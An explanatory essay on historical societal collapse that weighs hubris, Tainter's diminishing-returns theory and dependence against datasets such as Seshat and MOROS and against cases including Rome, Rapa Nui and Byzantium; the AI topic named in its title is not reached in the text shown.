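# Societal Collapse and Technological Overreach: What the Historical Evidence Shows, and What Carries Over to Dependence on AI

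## What collapse, complexity and technological overreach mean, and how they are measured

Societal collapse is a rapid and lasting loss of political and social complexity. Within a few generations, a society that had cities, paid officials, courts and long-distance trade has much less of all of them. A popular explanation is that civilizations fall by overreaching, as the things that helped them rise leave them too proud, too elaborate or too dependent on their own techniques. Writers have told this story about Rome, the Maya and Easter Island, often with their own times in mind.

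"Overreach" is used for three different claims, and evidence for one does not necessarily support the others. The **hubris claim** is that societies fall because overconfidence leads them or their rulers to attempt too much. The **complexity claim** is that they fall because adding complexity takes more and more resources and brings less and less benefit. The American archaeologist Joseph Tainter developed this claim into a general theory in 1988. Social complexity means the number of specialised roles, institutions and levels of control in a society, and the links between them. The **dependence claim** is that societies fall, or fail to recover, because they rely on a technique they cannot replace when it fails.

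A kingdom that lives by irrigation can illustrate the difference between hubris, complexity and dependence. In a case of hubris, the king ignores his engineers' advice and orders a canal that the treasury cannot pay for, and the state goes bankrupt. The complexity claim describes a kingdom where every king is prudent, but the good land already has water, so each new canal serves worse fields and needs more overseers and dredging than the last. Eventually farmers pay more in tax for the system than they gain from it. In a case of dependence, the canals are cheap and work so well that for two centuries nobody has farmed any other way. Then an earthquake breaks the main dam, and nobody alive knows how to raise a crop on rain.

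All three causes might be present in a real case, but each implies different evidence. If hubris is the cause, the judgement of rulers should make the difference. States in the same position whose rulers declined the venture should have lasted, and the records should show that somebody could have known better at the time. If complexity is the cause, prudent rulers would not have helped. The marginal return, the extra benefit from one more unit of investment, should decline long before the end, whether rulers were good or bad. Dependence requires neither pride nor rising costs, and a cheap and reliable technique may be the most dangerous kind, since people have every reason to drop the alternatives. If dependence is the cause, the trouble should start with the technique and spread to whatever relied on it. Two societies that suffer the same failure should then fare differently depending on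 their fallback, meaning the skills, tools and organisation they have for doing the task another way.

All three claims are easy to confirm in hindsight. Any state that has fallen failed at something it attempted, if only survival, so it can always be called overconfident. A fair test has to define in advance what counts as too much and what counts as a fall.

### What counts as a collapse

Tainter defines collapse as a rapid and significant loss of an established level of sociopolitical complexity. In *Theories and Models*, Roman (2023) lists the signs that go with this definition as the disappearance or steep decline of social ranks, specialised occupations, central control, monuments and literature, the flow of information, trade, and a single political unit that holds a large territory together. The list does not include population size.

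Jared Diamond, a geographer whose book *Collapse* (2005) did much to popularize the subject, defines collapse as a drastic fall in population, in political, economic or social complexity, or in both, over a considerable area and for a long time. An epidemic that killed half of a society's people and kept its population low for a century, but left its political and social organization intact, could be a collapse by Diamond's definition but not by Tainter's.

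In *The Mortality of States (MOROS) Dataset*, the global risk researcher Luke Kemp (2024) describes collapse as essentially the fall of a state. He defines a state as a set of central institutions that take resources by coercion from the population of a bounded territory and impose rules on it. But he also wants to separate genuine collapses from cases in which one elite merely replaced another, so the end of a state seems to be necessary but not sufficient for a collapse in his sense. The mere end of a state as a political unit, which may leave most of its people and techniques in place, needs a separate term, "state termination".

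The archaeologists Patricia McAnany and Norman Yoffee, who edited *Questioning Collapse* (2009), object to the vocabulary of collapse because they think most of the famous cases were transformations, in which people moved, reorganised and carried on. Monte Albán, a hilltop city in southern Mexico, is the kind of case they have in mind. In the ninth century CE its population fell, it lost control of the surrounding country and it built fewer monuments, which some scholars call the collapse of a civilization. But Hoyer, Bennett and colleagues (2023) point out in *Navigating polycrisis* that other settlements in the valley grew as the city shrank, and that the Zapotec language, religion and economic practices continued for centuries. The disagreement is partly about words, since both sides can accept all these facts. It still matters for theory, because why a capital emptied is a different question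 from why a people's way of life ended, and only the first arises at Monte Albán.

Whether the Roman state ended in 476 depends on whether the unit is the western empire or the Roman state as a whole. *Power laws in the Roman Empire* recounts that the western empire ended that year with Romulus Augustulus, while the eastern half, ruled from Constantinople, lasted until 1453. The eastern empire covered 2.54 million square kilometres in 550, more than the 2.21 million the western empire had covered in 400, according to *Cliopatria* (Bennett, Mutch and colleagues, 2025).

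Tainter's definition gives a mixed answer on whether the western Roman Empire collapsed. Central control from one capital disappeared across the west, but *Quantitative historical analysis uncovers a single dimension of complexity* (Turchin, Currie and colleagues, 2018) reports that Italy had writing, literature and coinage before Rome's great expansion and kept them after its fall. The answer may differ in other provinces. Diamond's definition gives a clearer yes, because a drastic political loss over so large an area is enough to meet it, even without a population count. A follower of McAnany and Yoffee would call the change a transformation, because Latin, Roman law and the Christian church all outlived the emperors.

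An end date in the MOROS data may reflect a change of political form. Kemp gives the example of Augustus turning the Roman Republic into an empire, even though Rome kept its lands, armies and taxes.

### Four databases

Testing the three claims on more than a handful of famous cases requires a list of societies described in the same terms. Most of this testing relies on four such lists.

Seshat: Global History Databank measures social complexity. To build it, Turchin and colleagues divided the world into ten regions and chose three areas in each: one where centralised societies appeared early, one where they appeared late and one in between. These 30 areas have fixed borders and typically measure about 100 by 100 kilometres, according to *Inferring Stochastic Dynamics Reveals Atypicality and Irreversibility in Social Change* (2026). For each area, the team listed the polities (independent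 political units, from villages to empires) that held it at every century mark, from as early as 9600 BCE to as late as 1900 CE depending on the area. The list contains 414 polities.

One record describes one polity by 51 variables, among them the population of its largest city, the number of ranks in its army, and whether it had professional judges. Research assistants collected the values, and historians and archaeologists checked them. The team then condensed the variables into nine characteristics: population, territory, size of the largest city, levels of hierarchy, government, infrastructure, writing and record-keeping, literature, and money. To get from nine numbers to one it used principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum on which the cases differ most:

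C = w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + w₉z₉

Each z is a polity's score on one characteristic relative to the average polity, and each w is that characteristic's weight. The nine weights came out nearly equal, so C is close to a plain average. C accounts for about 77 per cent of the variation among polities, which is the justification for ranking societies by complexity on a single scale. The scale leaves out some kinds of complexity. Turchin and colleagues mention the Aranda of Australia, whose highly complicated rules about who may marry whom add nothing to C.

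Seshat has two limitations for studying collapse. Its observations are a hundred years apart, which makes it hard to tell whether a loss was rapid. It can also miss a collapse because C describes whichever polity holds the area. If a large neighbour takes over at once, C barely falls, whatever happened to the people who lived there. Turchin and colleagues acknowledge that this hides some of the large decreases.

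Each record in **CrisisDB**, from the same circle of researchers, covers one period of turmoil. *All Crises are Unhappy in Their Own Way* (Hoyer, Holder and colleagues, 2025) describes 168 cases, from prehistoric to post-industrial societies. A record lists which of 13 outcomes occurred, such as an uprising, a civil war, an assassination, mass death or the break-up of the society, and gives the sources and a short reason for each coding decision. It also covers reforms made during the crisis or just after it. Hoyer and colleagues (2023) score severity by counting how many of the 13 outcomes occurred. This score is convenient but crude, because the murder of a ruler can raise it as much as mass death can.

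Kemp's Mortality of States dataset (**MOROS**) records the lifespans of over 440 states between 3100 BCE and 2021. Each record contains little more than a name and start and end dates, with the lowest and highest credible estimates where authorities disagree. The entries come mainly from Rein Taagepera's surveys of empires, Seshat, an encyclopedia of empires, and the Correlates of War Project, which covers states since 1815. Kemp added 22 states from other literature and excluded 30 polities whose dates or statehood were too doubtful, including the Maya, the Indus Valley civilization, Minoan Crete and Rapa Nui (Easter Island). The largest list of state deaths therefore omits several of the best-known collapses, so analyses of it cover a different set of events from popular books.

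CSER, the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge, also describes a stricter version, in which a state ends only when it loses its independence for more than 25 years, and a list of 59 "mega-empires" that each exceeded a million square kilometres. Apart from the dynastic changes in China, which Kemp marks, the data do not distinguish a ruinous collapse from a conquest, a coup or a new form of government. In *The vulnerability of aging states*, Scheffer, van Nes and colleagues (2023) used such lifespans to study whether states grow more fragile with age, so any answer concerns state termination.

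**Cliopatria** is a dataset of the territory that states and other political entities held over time. It began as 508 world maps, each for a particular year, on which one of its makers had redrawn borders by hand from historical atlases. Bennett and colleagues wrote software that turned the coloured patches into digital outlines, then corrected names and shapes themselves. The published version covers over 1,600 entities from 3400 BCE to 2024 CE in about 15,000 records, and Seshat's *Cliopatria* page now lists the number of entities as over 1,800. Each record contains an entity's name, outline and area for a span of years, with links to Wikipedia, to Seshat and to any larger entity it belonged to. The Middle Kingdom of Egypt, for instance, has a record for 1800 to 1701 BCE with an area of 395,596 square kilometres. A new record begins whenever the borders or other details change, so a researcher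 can see a state shrink or break up, but the data don't cover its officials, roads or schools.

### What limits every test

The commonest fault in writing on collapse is to study only the societies that fell. Suppose that 18 of 20 fallen states had spent heavily on monuments in their last century. That looks damning until somebody counts the survivors. What matters is a ratio:

P(monuments | fell) ÷ P(monuments | survived)

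If 90 of 100 surviving states had spent as heavily on monuments, the ratio is 0.9 ÷ 0.9, or 1, and the spending does not help explain collapse. If only 30 had, the ratio is 3 and the link is worth investigating. A book about twenty ruins lacks the data on surviving states needed for the bottom of the fraction. Hoyer and colleagues built CrisisDB partly because earlier work had relied on a small sample of well-known cases, such as the fall of Rome. The same mistake is possible within the history of one society. As Roman observes, barbarians had attacked the Roman frontier before without bringing the empire down, so blaming the last attack means selecting it only because the empire fell afterward.

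Databases reduce this bias but introduce another, because they tend to miss short-lived states. Seshat's sample omits any polity that held an area only between two century marks. A state that lasted 40 years, starting at a random date, had a 40 per cent chance of being included, while one that lasted a century was certain to be. Cliopatria, with rare exceptions, includes only polities that lasted at least 50 years and covered 5,000 square kilometres. MOROS excludes city-states. If many states ended early and left no record, young states will appear less likely to end than they were.

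Kemp dates the end of the Bronze Age network of states around the eastern Mediterranean to 1177 BCE, but says the process took decades. Experts who date the end of a state seldom say what they mean by an end, so two end dates in the same dataset may record different kinds of event. Deciding what counts as one state matters as much. Seshat divides the Roman Republic into early, middle and late polities, which gives three fairly short lifespans, whereas *The Characteristic Time Scale of Cultural Evolution* (2022) treats them as one continuous sequence of nearly five centuries.

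About 3,700 of the roughly 21,000 data points in the 2018 Seshat study had no usable evidence behind them. Discarding the incomplete records would have removed nearly half the rows and left a single observation for Australia and Oceania, so Turchin and colleagues made 20 copies of the data and filled the gaps in each with plausible values, drawn partly at random so that they varied between copies. Where two experts disagreed, each opinion was equally likely to be selected. Where an expert gave a range, such as a population of 1,000 to 2,000, the software drew from a bell curve centred on 1,500 with a standard deviation of 304, which puts one draw in ten outside the range. Where nothing was known, the software predicted the value from the polity's other characteristics and added random error.

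The spread across the 20 copies fairly represents the doubt that the coders recorded, but it cannot correct a bias that all the experts share. A historian who knows that a state fell in a certain decade may well read decay into the decades before. The gaps are also unlikely to be random, because a society that stops writing and building leaves less to code. Filling the gaps from patterns in intact societies may work poorly for a society that is collapsing. Cliopatria does not yet encode doubt. For around 600 CE, three databases all show the Avars, a people from the steppe, holding much of modern Romania and Hungary, but they differ widely on how far the Avars reached into Ukraine and Poland. Bennett and colleagues also warn that the steady borders of ancient Egypt may reflect thin records more than a stable state.

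The last problem bears the name of Francis Galton, who raised it against comparative anthropology in the 1880s. Statistical tests usually assume that cases are independent, and societies copy, trade with, conquer and inherit from one another. Successive Chinese dynasties took over much of the same administration. The Bronze Age states of 1177 BCE went down as neighbours in one network, so to count each of them as a separate confirmation of some theory is to count one event several times. A standard correction shows how much this can cost. If *n* cases fall into groups of *m*, and cases within a group resemble one another with correlation *r*, they are worth only about

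n ÷ (1 + (m − 1)r)

independent cases. With 400 states in groups of ten and a correlation of 0.3, that comes to 108.

Seshat's builders spread their 30 areas over the globe to limit this problem. They also tested whether relationships among the nine characteristics in nine regions could predict the values in the tenth, and repeated this for every region. This was a sensible precaution, but some regions had little data, and the test for Australia and Oceania used only one polity with complete data.

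Studies can also depend on one another. MOROS takes some of its entries from Seshat, CrisisDB belongs to the Seshat project, and Bennett and colleagues checked Cliopatria against Seshat's territory figures. *Cliodynamics in indexed scientific literature (2003–2026)*, a survey of mathematical approaches to history, found eight quantitative works on the evolution of social complexity, six of which draw on Seshat. If two of those six agree, it may be because both used the same coder's judgement.

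## The claim that hubris brings societies down

People blamed the fall of states on the pride of rulers long before anyone studied collapse systematically. Tainter (1988), in *The Collapse of Complex Societies*, mentions Mesopotamian writers who believed the empire of Akkad ended because the gods sent invaders to punish its impious kings. The Greek tragedians gave the idea its usual form, in which success spoils a man, he loses his sense of proportion (*hubris*), and he ruins himself by attempting the impossible. Gibbon, Toynbee and Wright turned this story about individuals into theories about whole societies, but their theories are rather different.

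The English historian Edward Gibbon called Rome's decline "the natural and inevitable effect of immoderate greatness" in *General Observations on the Fall of the Roman Empire*, because conquest multiplied the causes of destruction until the empire gave way under its own weight. He printed the essay in 1781, but Liberty Matters' *Edward Gibbon* (2026) dates its composition to 1773 or 1774, when he had barely begun his research, and traces the thought to the philosopher David Hume. Hume's private notes describe a mechanism that Gibbon's sentence lacks. A conquering state expands until it reaches poor and distant peoples, where it cannot easily feed large armies. Its leading men drift away from the frontier and forget how to fight, and the foreign soldiers who replace them become the real masters. This sequence doesn't require pride, and if ruin follows inevitably from size, a modest emperor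 who inherited the conquests would have fared no better than a vain one. The passage therefore supports the hubris claim less than its reputation suggests.

Arnold Toynbee, a British historian who compared about twenty civilizations in *A Study of History*, came closer. He held that a society grows by solving problems, but that the people who solve one problem are unlikely to solve the next because they come to worship their old solution. Macedon's phalanx, a dense block of spearmen, beat the Greek cities in 338 BCE. The Macedonians then relied on it for 170 years, until the more flexible Roman legions broke it at Pydna. Toynbee saw the same habit outside war. Americans had done so well with paddle steamers on their rivers that they were slower than the British to adopt the screw propeller at sea.

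The Canadian writer Ronald Wright introduced the "progress trap" in lectures in 2004. Wright (2019), in *Can We Still Dodge the Progress Trap?*, defines it as a chain of successes that leads to disaster once it reaches a certain scale. In one of his examples, recounted in a Quill and Quire review, hunters made progress when they learned to kill two mammoths instead of one, but when they drove 200 over a cliff they had a feast and then a famine. Irrigation made the Sumerians' fields fertile and later filled them with salt. Wright's explanation points to short-sightedness more than arrogance. In a passage reproduced in Queen's University's *Biogeochemistry and Global Change* (2008), he suspects that people are bad at foreseeing distant consequences because their ancestors lived from hand to mouth for millions of years.

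Put together, the argument runs like this:

1. A society succeeds with some method, such as conquest, a weapon or a way of farming.
2. Success makes its leaders overrate the method, and they extend it to places or scales where it no longer works.
3. Somebody could have known this in time, and the leaders had another course open to them.
4. They carried on out of overconfidence, rather than ignorance, rivalry or lack of choice.
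5. The damage was more than the society could absorb, so it collapsed.

Examples of success followed by overuse are easy to find, but blaming hubris for a collapse also requires evidence that leaders had a usable warning, that they refused it out of pride, and that the mistake was big enough to bring down a society. Gibbon calls Rome's decline "inevitable", which implies that its leaders had no alternative, and Wright thinks that people seldom see the danger until it is too late, so neither shows that leaders had a warning they could have used.

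### Tainter's objection

Tainter classes Toynbee's theory as "mystical", meaning that it explains collapse by qualities nobody can observe or measure. Toynbee wrote of civilizations losing their "creative power", and it is hard to see how a researcher would measure that. Such accounts also rest on value judgements, which differ between scholars. Toynbee saw imperial expansion as a sign of social disintegration, while the anthropologist Alfred Kroeber counted Egypt's expansion as a period of success.

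Tainter also argues, more persuasively I think, that bad government is too common to explain collapse, which is rare. Many historians say that the Roman elite was corrupt and exploitative by the first century BCE, but the western empire did not fall until some five hundred years later. A theory that blames greed or folly doesn't explain collapse unless it also explains why some elites ruin the population they live on while most do not.

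This criticism is slightly unfair to Toynbee's military examples, since anyone can check whether an army changed its weapons. But a defeat fits his theory whether or not the army had kept improving. Toynbee records that the Assyrians improved their army continuously until their enemies destroyed them in 614–610 BCE, and he explains their fall by aggression instead of complacency. He also treats the Roman defeat at Adrianople in 378 CE as the penalty for centuries of complacency, yet the army destroyed there belonged to the eastern emperor, and the eastern half of the empire outlasted the western half. Florian Jehn's survey of the field on Existential Crunch describes the whole school descended from Gibbon as discredited today, partly because its authors tend to rank some cultures above others.

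### Overstretch and broken obligations

A researcher could test the hubris claim without hindsight by comparing the cost of a state's commitments with its revenue, looking for dated warnings in letters and memoranda, and checking whether the ruler still met officials who disagreed with him. No study described here does all of this, but two theories include factors that people could have observed in advance.

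The British historian Paul Kennedy proposed one of them, "imperial overstretch", in *The Rise and Fall of the Great Powers* (1987). A state is overstretched when its interests and obligations add up to more than it can defend at the same time. Kennedy's mechanism works through relative growth. Suppose that a power spends 10 per cent of its output on defence, that its economy grows by 1 per cent a year while its rivals grow by 3 per cent, and that the cost of defence keeps pace with the rivals. After 50 years the burden is

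10% × (1.03 ÷ 1.01)⁵⁰ ≈ 27%

of output, although the power has not taken on a single new commitment. The extra spending leaves less for investment, which slows growth further. Pride may stop a government from giving up a province it cannot afford, but the arithmetic would press on a humble government too.

Assyria looks more like a state that chose to overstretch itself. In Toynbee's account, its kings invaded Egypt in 675, 674 and 671 BCE and found that they could beat the Egyptian army but not hold the country. They had to put down a revolt in 667 and conquer Egypt again in 663, and the Egyptians expelled the Assyrian garrisons soon afterwards. King Ashurbanipal then prudently let Egypt go, but Assyria still fell to other enemies about forty years later.

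Overstretch has a poor record as a predictor of collapse, though Kennedy was mainly trying to explain how great powers lose their rank. Habsburg Spain repeatedly defaulted on its debts and lost its primacy in Europe, but it remained a state. In 1987 Kennedy warned that the United States risked overstretch. He also wrote that the Soviet Union, despite its difficulties, was not close to collapse, but it broke up four years later. The size of a state's territory can't be used to measure overstretch either, since a large state may have commitments well within its means.

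The other testable theory concerns what rulers owe to taxpayers. *Moral Collapse and State Failure* (Blanton et al., 2020) starts from collective action theory, which deals with when people will contribute to a common good that they could enjoy without contributing. When a government depends on its people's taxes, labour and military service, people will contribute as long as they believe that others do too and that the rulers spend the money for general benefit. A king who lives on income from his own mines or estates doesn't need this trust. Misrule should therefore do more harm in a well-governed state, because it cuts off the revenue that good government depends on.

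Blanton's team scored 30 premodern states for good government, based on their public goods, their capacity to hear complaints and discipline officials, and the limits they placed on rulers. States with good government kept their main policies for 166 years on average and the more authoritarian ones for 152, a difference that chance could easily produce. Some states suffered a "major" decline, with political breakdown across the whole system and heavy losses of population and farming, while others suffered only a "minor" one. Among the 19 states in these two groups, those with major declines had higher scores for good government (p = 0.04, meaning that a gap this large would arise about one time in 25 if there were no real difference). The team suggests that good government had tied regions and social groups together through roads and markets, so more of society broke down when the state failed.

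With 19 states, recoding one or two might move the result past the usual threshold of 0.05. This comparison also does not measure how leaders behaved, which is a more serious problem for the hubris claim. That part of the argument rests on four cases, chosen because the histories seemed to point to moral failure by leaders.

| State | What its leaders did | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Ming China | Emperors neglected government from the early 15th century; the Wanli emperor (1572–1620) used his eunuchs to extract wealth illegally | Rebellion, then the end of the dynasty in 1644 |
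| Mughal India | From about the 1650s Aurangzeb gave up religious neutrality and taxed Hindus more than Muslims | Revolts; by the mid-18th century the empire could not resist the East India Company |
| Rome | Commodus (180–192) neglected government to perform as a gladiator | More than a century of crisis; the western empire lasted until 476 |
| Venice | In the 1620s the ruling council failed to remove a doge (the head of state) whose family broke the law | Slow weakening; surrender to Napoleon in 1797 |

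The long gap between misrule and collapse weakens the claim. China's emperors neglected their duties for some two hundred years before the Ming dynasty fell, and Venice survived for about 170 years after its scandal. The case against Wanli is stronger than the paper suggests, because it gives him his father's dates, 1567–1572, when his actual reign ended only 24 years before the fall. Every case also involved other causes. Rome was short of money and soldiers when Commodus took over, Venice was losing its trade to the Atlantic ports, and Aurangzeb spent his last decades on a costly war in southern India. Rome had also recovered from a ruler much like Commodus before. Nero neglected government for the stage, and his fall in 68 CE brought a civil war, but Vespasian restored order within two years.

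Blanton and colleagues write that the leaders "inexplicably" abandoned their principles, so Tainter's complaint about unexplained folly applies to their account. More usefully, Blanton says in a Field Museum press release (2020) that the calamities were probably avoidable, and that citizens had trusted their rulers' sense of duty when they needed institutions to limit the harm. Venice had such an institution, an impeachment process it had used several times, and it kept good government far longer than the other three. One case cannot prove that such institutions work, but researchers could make the same comparison across many states.

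### Rapa Nui

The best-known parable of overreach comes from Rapa Nui, or Easter Island, which covers 164 square kilometres and lies about 3,500 kilometres west of South America. Polynesians settled the island by the 13th century, lived in scattered communities along the coast, and carved and moved giant statues called moai until the 17th century, according to *Megalithic statue (moai) production on Rapa Nui (Easter Island, Chile)* (2025).

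In Diamond's *Collapse*, the Easter Islanders cut down their palm forest for gardens, fuel and canoes, and for timber and rope to move the statues that rival chiefs put up to outdo one another. The soil washed away, and people could no longer build canoes fit for the open sea. Hunger, war and cannibalism followed, and a population of perhaps 15,000 or more fell steeply before the first Europeans landed in 1722. The story seems to fit the hubris claim well because the island is so small that whoever felled the last palm could see there were no others.

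Diamond attributed Rapa Nui's deforestation partly to folly and partly to the island's environment. He and the archaeologist Barry Rolett compared 69 Pacific islands and found that forests had suffered most on islands that were dry, cool, small or remote. Rapa Nui had nearly all the risk factors. Polynesians who cleared land in much the same way elsewhere often kept their trees, so much of the difference came from the islands rather than the character of the islanders.

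The archaeologists Terry Hunt and Carl Lipo dispute almost every step of the story in *The Statues That Walked* (2011). They put settlement at about 1200, several centuries later than Diamond did, which leaves less time for a large population to grow. They argue that rats that arrived with the settlers ate the palm nuts, so the forest could not regrow even where nobody felled a tree. Moving the statues took little timber, because people could walk them upright. In a trial, 18 people used ropes to rock a replica weighing over four tonnes from side to side, and moved it 100 metres in 40 minutes. Hunt and Lipo think the real disaster came after 1722, with foreign diseases and slave raids.

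The evidence on farming is mixed. The islanders covered some fields with broken stone, which keeps the soil moist and adds minerals. In 2024 Dylan Davis, working with Hunt, Lipo and others, used satellite images to estimate that these rock gardens covered only about 0.76 square kilometres, far less than earlier estimates, and that the island could have fed about 3,000 people. If so, the population could not have collapsed from 15,000. But in 2015 Christopher Stevenson and colleagues dated obsidian tools from three parts of the island and concluded that people had begun to use the drier and poorer land less before 1722, while still using a wetter and more fertile area near the coast, which suggests hardship in some places.

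Population estimates give clearer evidence against a collapse. Archaeologists often use the number of radiocarbon dates from each period to roughly estimate its population. *Approximate Bayesian Computation of radiocarbon and paleoenvironmental record shows population resilience* (2021), whose authors include Hunt and Lipo, compares four models of the island's population, with and without effects from forest loss and climate. For each model, a computer simulates many possible histories and keeps those that produce a pattern of dates similar to the real one. There are too few dates to identify the best model, but none of the four shows a collapse before European contact.

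In *Ancient Rapanui genomes reveal resilience and pre-European contact with the Americas*, Moreno-Mayar, Sousa da Mota and colleagues (2024) sequenced the genomes of 15 islanders whose remains date from between 1670 and 1950. When a population shrinks sharply, the survivors' descendants share more ancestors and so have less varied DNA for generations. The team simulated the genomes that various population histories would produce, and could reject a severe population fall in the 1600s. The method estimates the number of people who had children rather than the whole population, and a mild or brief fall would leave a fainter trace. According to a summary by Nature Asia, the genomes indicate a small population that grew steadily until the 1860s, when Peruvian slave raiders carried off a third of it.

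Moreno-Mayar told the University of Copenhagen (2024) that he considers the idea of ecological suicide part of a colonial narrative about people supposedly too primitive to manage their own resources. The genomic evidence doesn't show where the idea came from, but it does remove the idea's main support. The parable is still right about the loss of the forest, which was nearly complete, hard to reverse and at least partly the islanders' own doing. But the islanders changed how they farmed and carried on. Rapa Nui is therefore better evidence that a society can survive a very large mistake than that such mistakes destroy societies.

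### Why leaders ignore warnings

Overconfidence can still help explain particular decisions. Toynbee pointed out that the people who solved the last problem are usually in power when the next one arrives, so those best placed to act on a warning have the most reason to defend the old method. Rulers can also stop hearing bad news. The Wanli emperor stayed secluded in his palace and avoided the officials who opposed him. Historians can check for both problems by using records from the time to see who held office and whom the ruler agreed to meet.

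Overconfidence explains Athens' vote to send an expedition to Sicily in 415 BCE about as well as anything could. According to the Athenian historian Thucydides, the general Nicias warned the assembly against seeking new enemies abroad while the city still had dangerous ones at home. When that failed, he stressed how enormous a force the expedition would need, hoping to put the voters off, but they approved it. Two years later Athens had lost nearly the entire force. Thucydides wrote knowing this outcome, which may have shaped his account.

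Hubris does not explain what happened next. Athens fought on for nine years, surrendered in 404 and restored its democracy the following year. The city survived the blunder partly because it still had resources, including 1,000 talents of silver it had set aside in 431 for an emergency. In 412 the assembly voted to spend the silver, and Athens built new ships.

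## The theory of diminishing returns on complexity

Athens recovered from its failed expedition to Sicily partly because it had silver in reserve. Tainter's theory describes how an older, more complex society can end up with no reserves, even if its rulers never do anything as rash. Each measure they take may be sensible at the time, but each tends to require more resources than the last and achieve less, until the society uses everything it has to maintain its current condition.

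### How solving problems uses up reserves

Tainter regards societies as organisations for solving problems. When neighbours raid, harvests fail or farmers quarrel over water, people add a garrison, a granary or a judge. These additions make the society more complex and require energy, because somebody has to feed the soldiers and the judge. Before people burned coal and oil, most of that energy came from human labour, so farmers in a more complex society had to work harder.

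People usually try the easiest solutions first. They farm the best land and mine the shallowest seams, then turn to poorer land and deeper seams when they need more. Tainter (2006), in *Social complexity and sustainability*, cites figures from northern Greece, where an extra hour of work adds about 15 times as much to the harvest for a farmer who works 200 hours per hectare a year as for one who works 2,000. Between 1850 and 1910, American dairy farmers used winter milking, better feed and stricter hygiene to get 50 per cent more milk from each cow, but they got 17.5 per cent less for each hour they worked.

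Governments run into the same problem. When a ruler first hands out free bread, people are grateful. After a few years they feel entitled to it, so continuing the handouts wins no extra loyalty and stopping them might start a riot.

Tainter thinks that few societies manage to stop adding complexity once the returns become poor, because new problems keep arising and a farming population that has filled its land can't walk away from them as hunter-gatherers can. Such a society has to add more complexity just to keep what it has. Eventually it uses up its surplus maintaining itself and has no reserves for a great invasion or a series of bad harvests. Its people also get less in return for their taxes, so provinces have a reason to break away and peasants have little reason to resist an invader.

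From then on, Tainter writes, collapse becomes "a mathematical likelihood" that requires little more than time. If a shock too large for a society to handle has a 1 per cent chance of arriving each year, the chance of at least one within 200 years is 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 87 per cent. But a healthy society also faces some risk every year, and it too will meet disaster if it lasts long enough. If the yearly chance is 0.1 per cent, the chance over 200 years is about 18 per cent. The theory therefore depends on falling returns making the yearly chance much higher, not on the passage of time.

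### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented, and serve only to illustrate the mechanism. Suppose that a society with complexity C gets benefits worth 100√C and pays costs of 5C. The square root makes each addition worth less than the one before. What the society has left over for emergencies is

N = 100√C − 5C

| Complexity (C) | Benefits | Costs | Left over (N) |
|---|---|---|---|
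| 4 | 200 | 20 | 180 |
| 100 | 1,000 | 500 | 500 |
| 324 | 1,800 | 1,620 | 180 |
| 400 | 2,000 | 2,000 | 0 |

One more unit of complexity adds about 50/√C to the benefits and 5 to the costs. These increases are equal at C = 100, where the surplus peaks at 500. At C = 324, another unit still adds 5 to the costs but less than 3 to the benefits.

Suppose that repelling an invasion takes 200. The society at C = 100 can do this and have 300 left. The society at C = 324 produces nearly twice as much and would look richer and stronger, but it is 20 short. It has no more to spare than a society at C = 4, so a province that broke away and lived far more simply might lose nothing. Tainter uses this reasoning to explain why people sometimes don't fight to preserve a great state.

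The example also shows that Tainter's theory places the danger too early. Marginal returns fall from the beginning here, yet the society is at its best at C = 100. The danger begins only when added complexity uses more resources than it brings in, whereas Tainter says that a society becomes increasingly vulnerable as soon as its marginal returns begin to decline. His examples from farming and dairying show that returns fall, but not that anyone had passed the peak.

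### Rome

Conquest was at first a very cheap solution for Rome. In 167 BCE the Romans seized the treasury of Macedonia and stopped taxing themselves. Annexing the kingdom of Pergamon in 130 BCE doubled the state budget to 200 million sesterces, and Pompey's conquest of Syria helped raise it to 340 million. But Rome could loot a treasury only once, while the garrison in the new province needed pay every year. The remaining neighbours were either too strong to conquer, like the Parthians in the east, or too poor to be worth conquering. Tainter doubts that Britain ever repaid the cost of its conquest.

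Augustus largely ended the expansion, and the empire then had to rely on farm taxes, whose rates seldom changed. Emperors who needed more money put less silver in the coins. Nero began this in 64 CE, and by the reign of Septimius Severus (193–211) the denarius averaged only 58 per cent silver. In the 260s the coin that had largely replaced it contained less than 5 per cent. Meanwhile a legionary's yearly pay rose from 225 denarii under Augustus to 750 by 235.

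Tainter's evidence that reserves shrank is mixed. When Antoninus Pius died in 161, he left 675 million denarii in the treasury, more than five times the state's yearly income in the middle of Augustus's reign. Almost 150 years after Augustus died, a careful emperor could evidently still save a great deal. Antoninus's successor, Marcus Aurelius, faced a plague and long wars with Germanic tribes. He spent the whole sum and had to auction palace valuables.

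Between 235 and 284, invasions and civil wars nearly destroyed the Roman empire, which had at least 27 recognised emperors in that time. Diocletian and Constantine saved it by making the state much larger. The army had just over 300,000 men before the crisis and between 500,000 and 600,000 after their reforms, and the bureaucracy may also have doubled. The spending on this larger state won no new territory or booty. Landowners owed tax on their fields whether or not they had planted them. In some provinces farmers abandoned between a third and a half of the arable land, and the government made their neighbours or their town pay the tax on it. By the fifth century some people in Gaul were inviting the invaders in.

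The aftermath of the western empire's fall supports Tainter's account better than its decline does. The Germanic kingdoms that replaced the empire fought off Huns and Arabs with smaller armies and cheaper governments. North Africa grew more prosperous under the Vandals, but its prosperity then declined when the emperor Justinian reconquered it and brought back imperial taxes. We would expect the opposite if the invaders alone had caused the fall.

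### Byzantium

The eastern half of the empire faced a similar crisis in the seventh century and responded in the opposite way. Plague had killed a quarter to a third of its people from 541 onwards. A 26-year war with Persia exhausted it, and Arab armies then took Syria, Palestine and Egypt, its richest provinces.

The Byzantines no longer had enough taxpayers to double their army as Diocletian had. The emperor Heraclius halved soldiers' pay in 616, and the government halved it again around 659. When it couldn't afford even that, it gave soldiers land in return for hereditary military service. The men now fed themselves and fought better because they were defending their own farms. The government merged the civil administration of the provinces into the army. Cities across Anatolia shrank to fortified hilltops, few people learned more than basic reading and arithmetic, and writers produced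 little except lives of saints.

This simpler state survived, regained Greece in the eighth century, nearly doubled its territory after 840 and was the leading power in the region by the early eleventh century. Tainter calls what the Byzantines did systematic simplification, and considers it extremely rare. In McKenzie's *Fragile, impermanent things* (2025), an interview for the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, Tainter says it is the only case he knows in which a society simplified and survived, and that the Byzantines did it because they had no other option. He does not expect any society to simplify voluntarily, since even people who cut back will eventually face a problem that makes them spend again.

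### Postponing the decline

New energy offers a less painful way out. If a new fuel halved the cost of complexity in the worked example, from 5C to 2.5C, the surplus at C = 324 would rise from 180 to 990, easily enough to cope with the invasion. The best level of complexity would rise to C = 400. Beyond that level, the surplus would shrink as before, reaching zero at C = 1,600.

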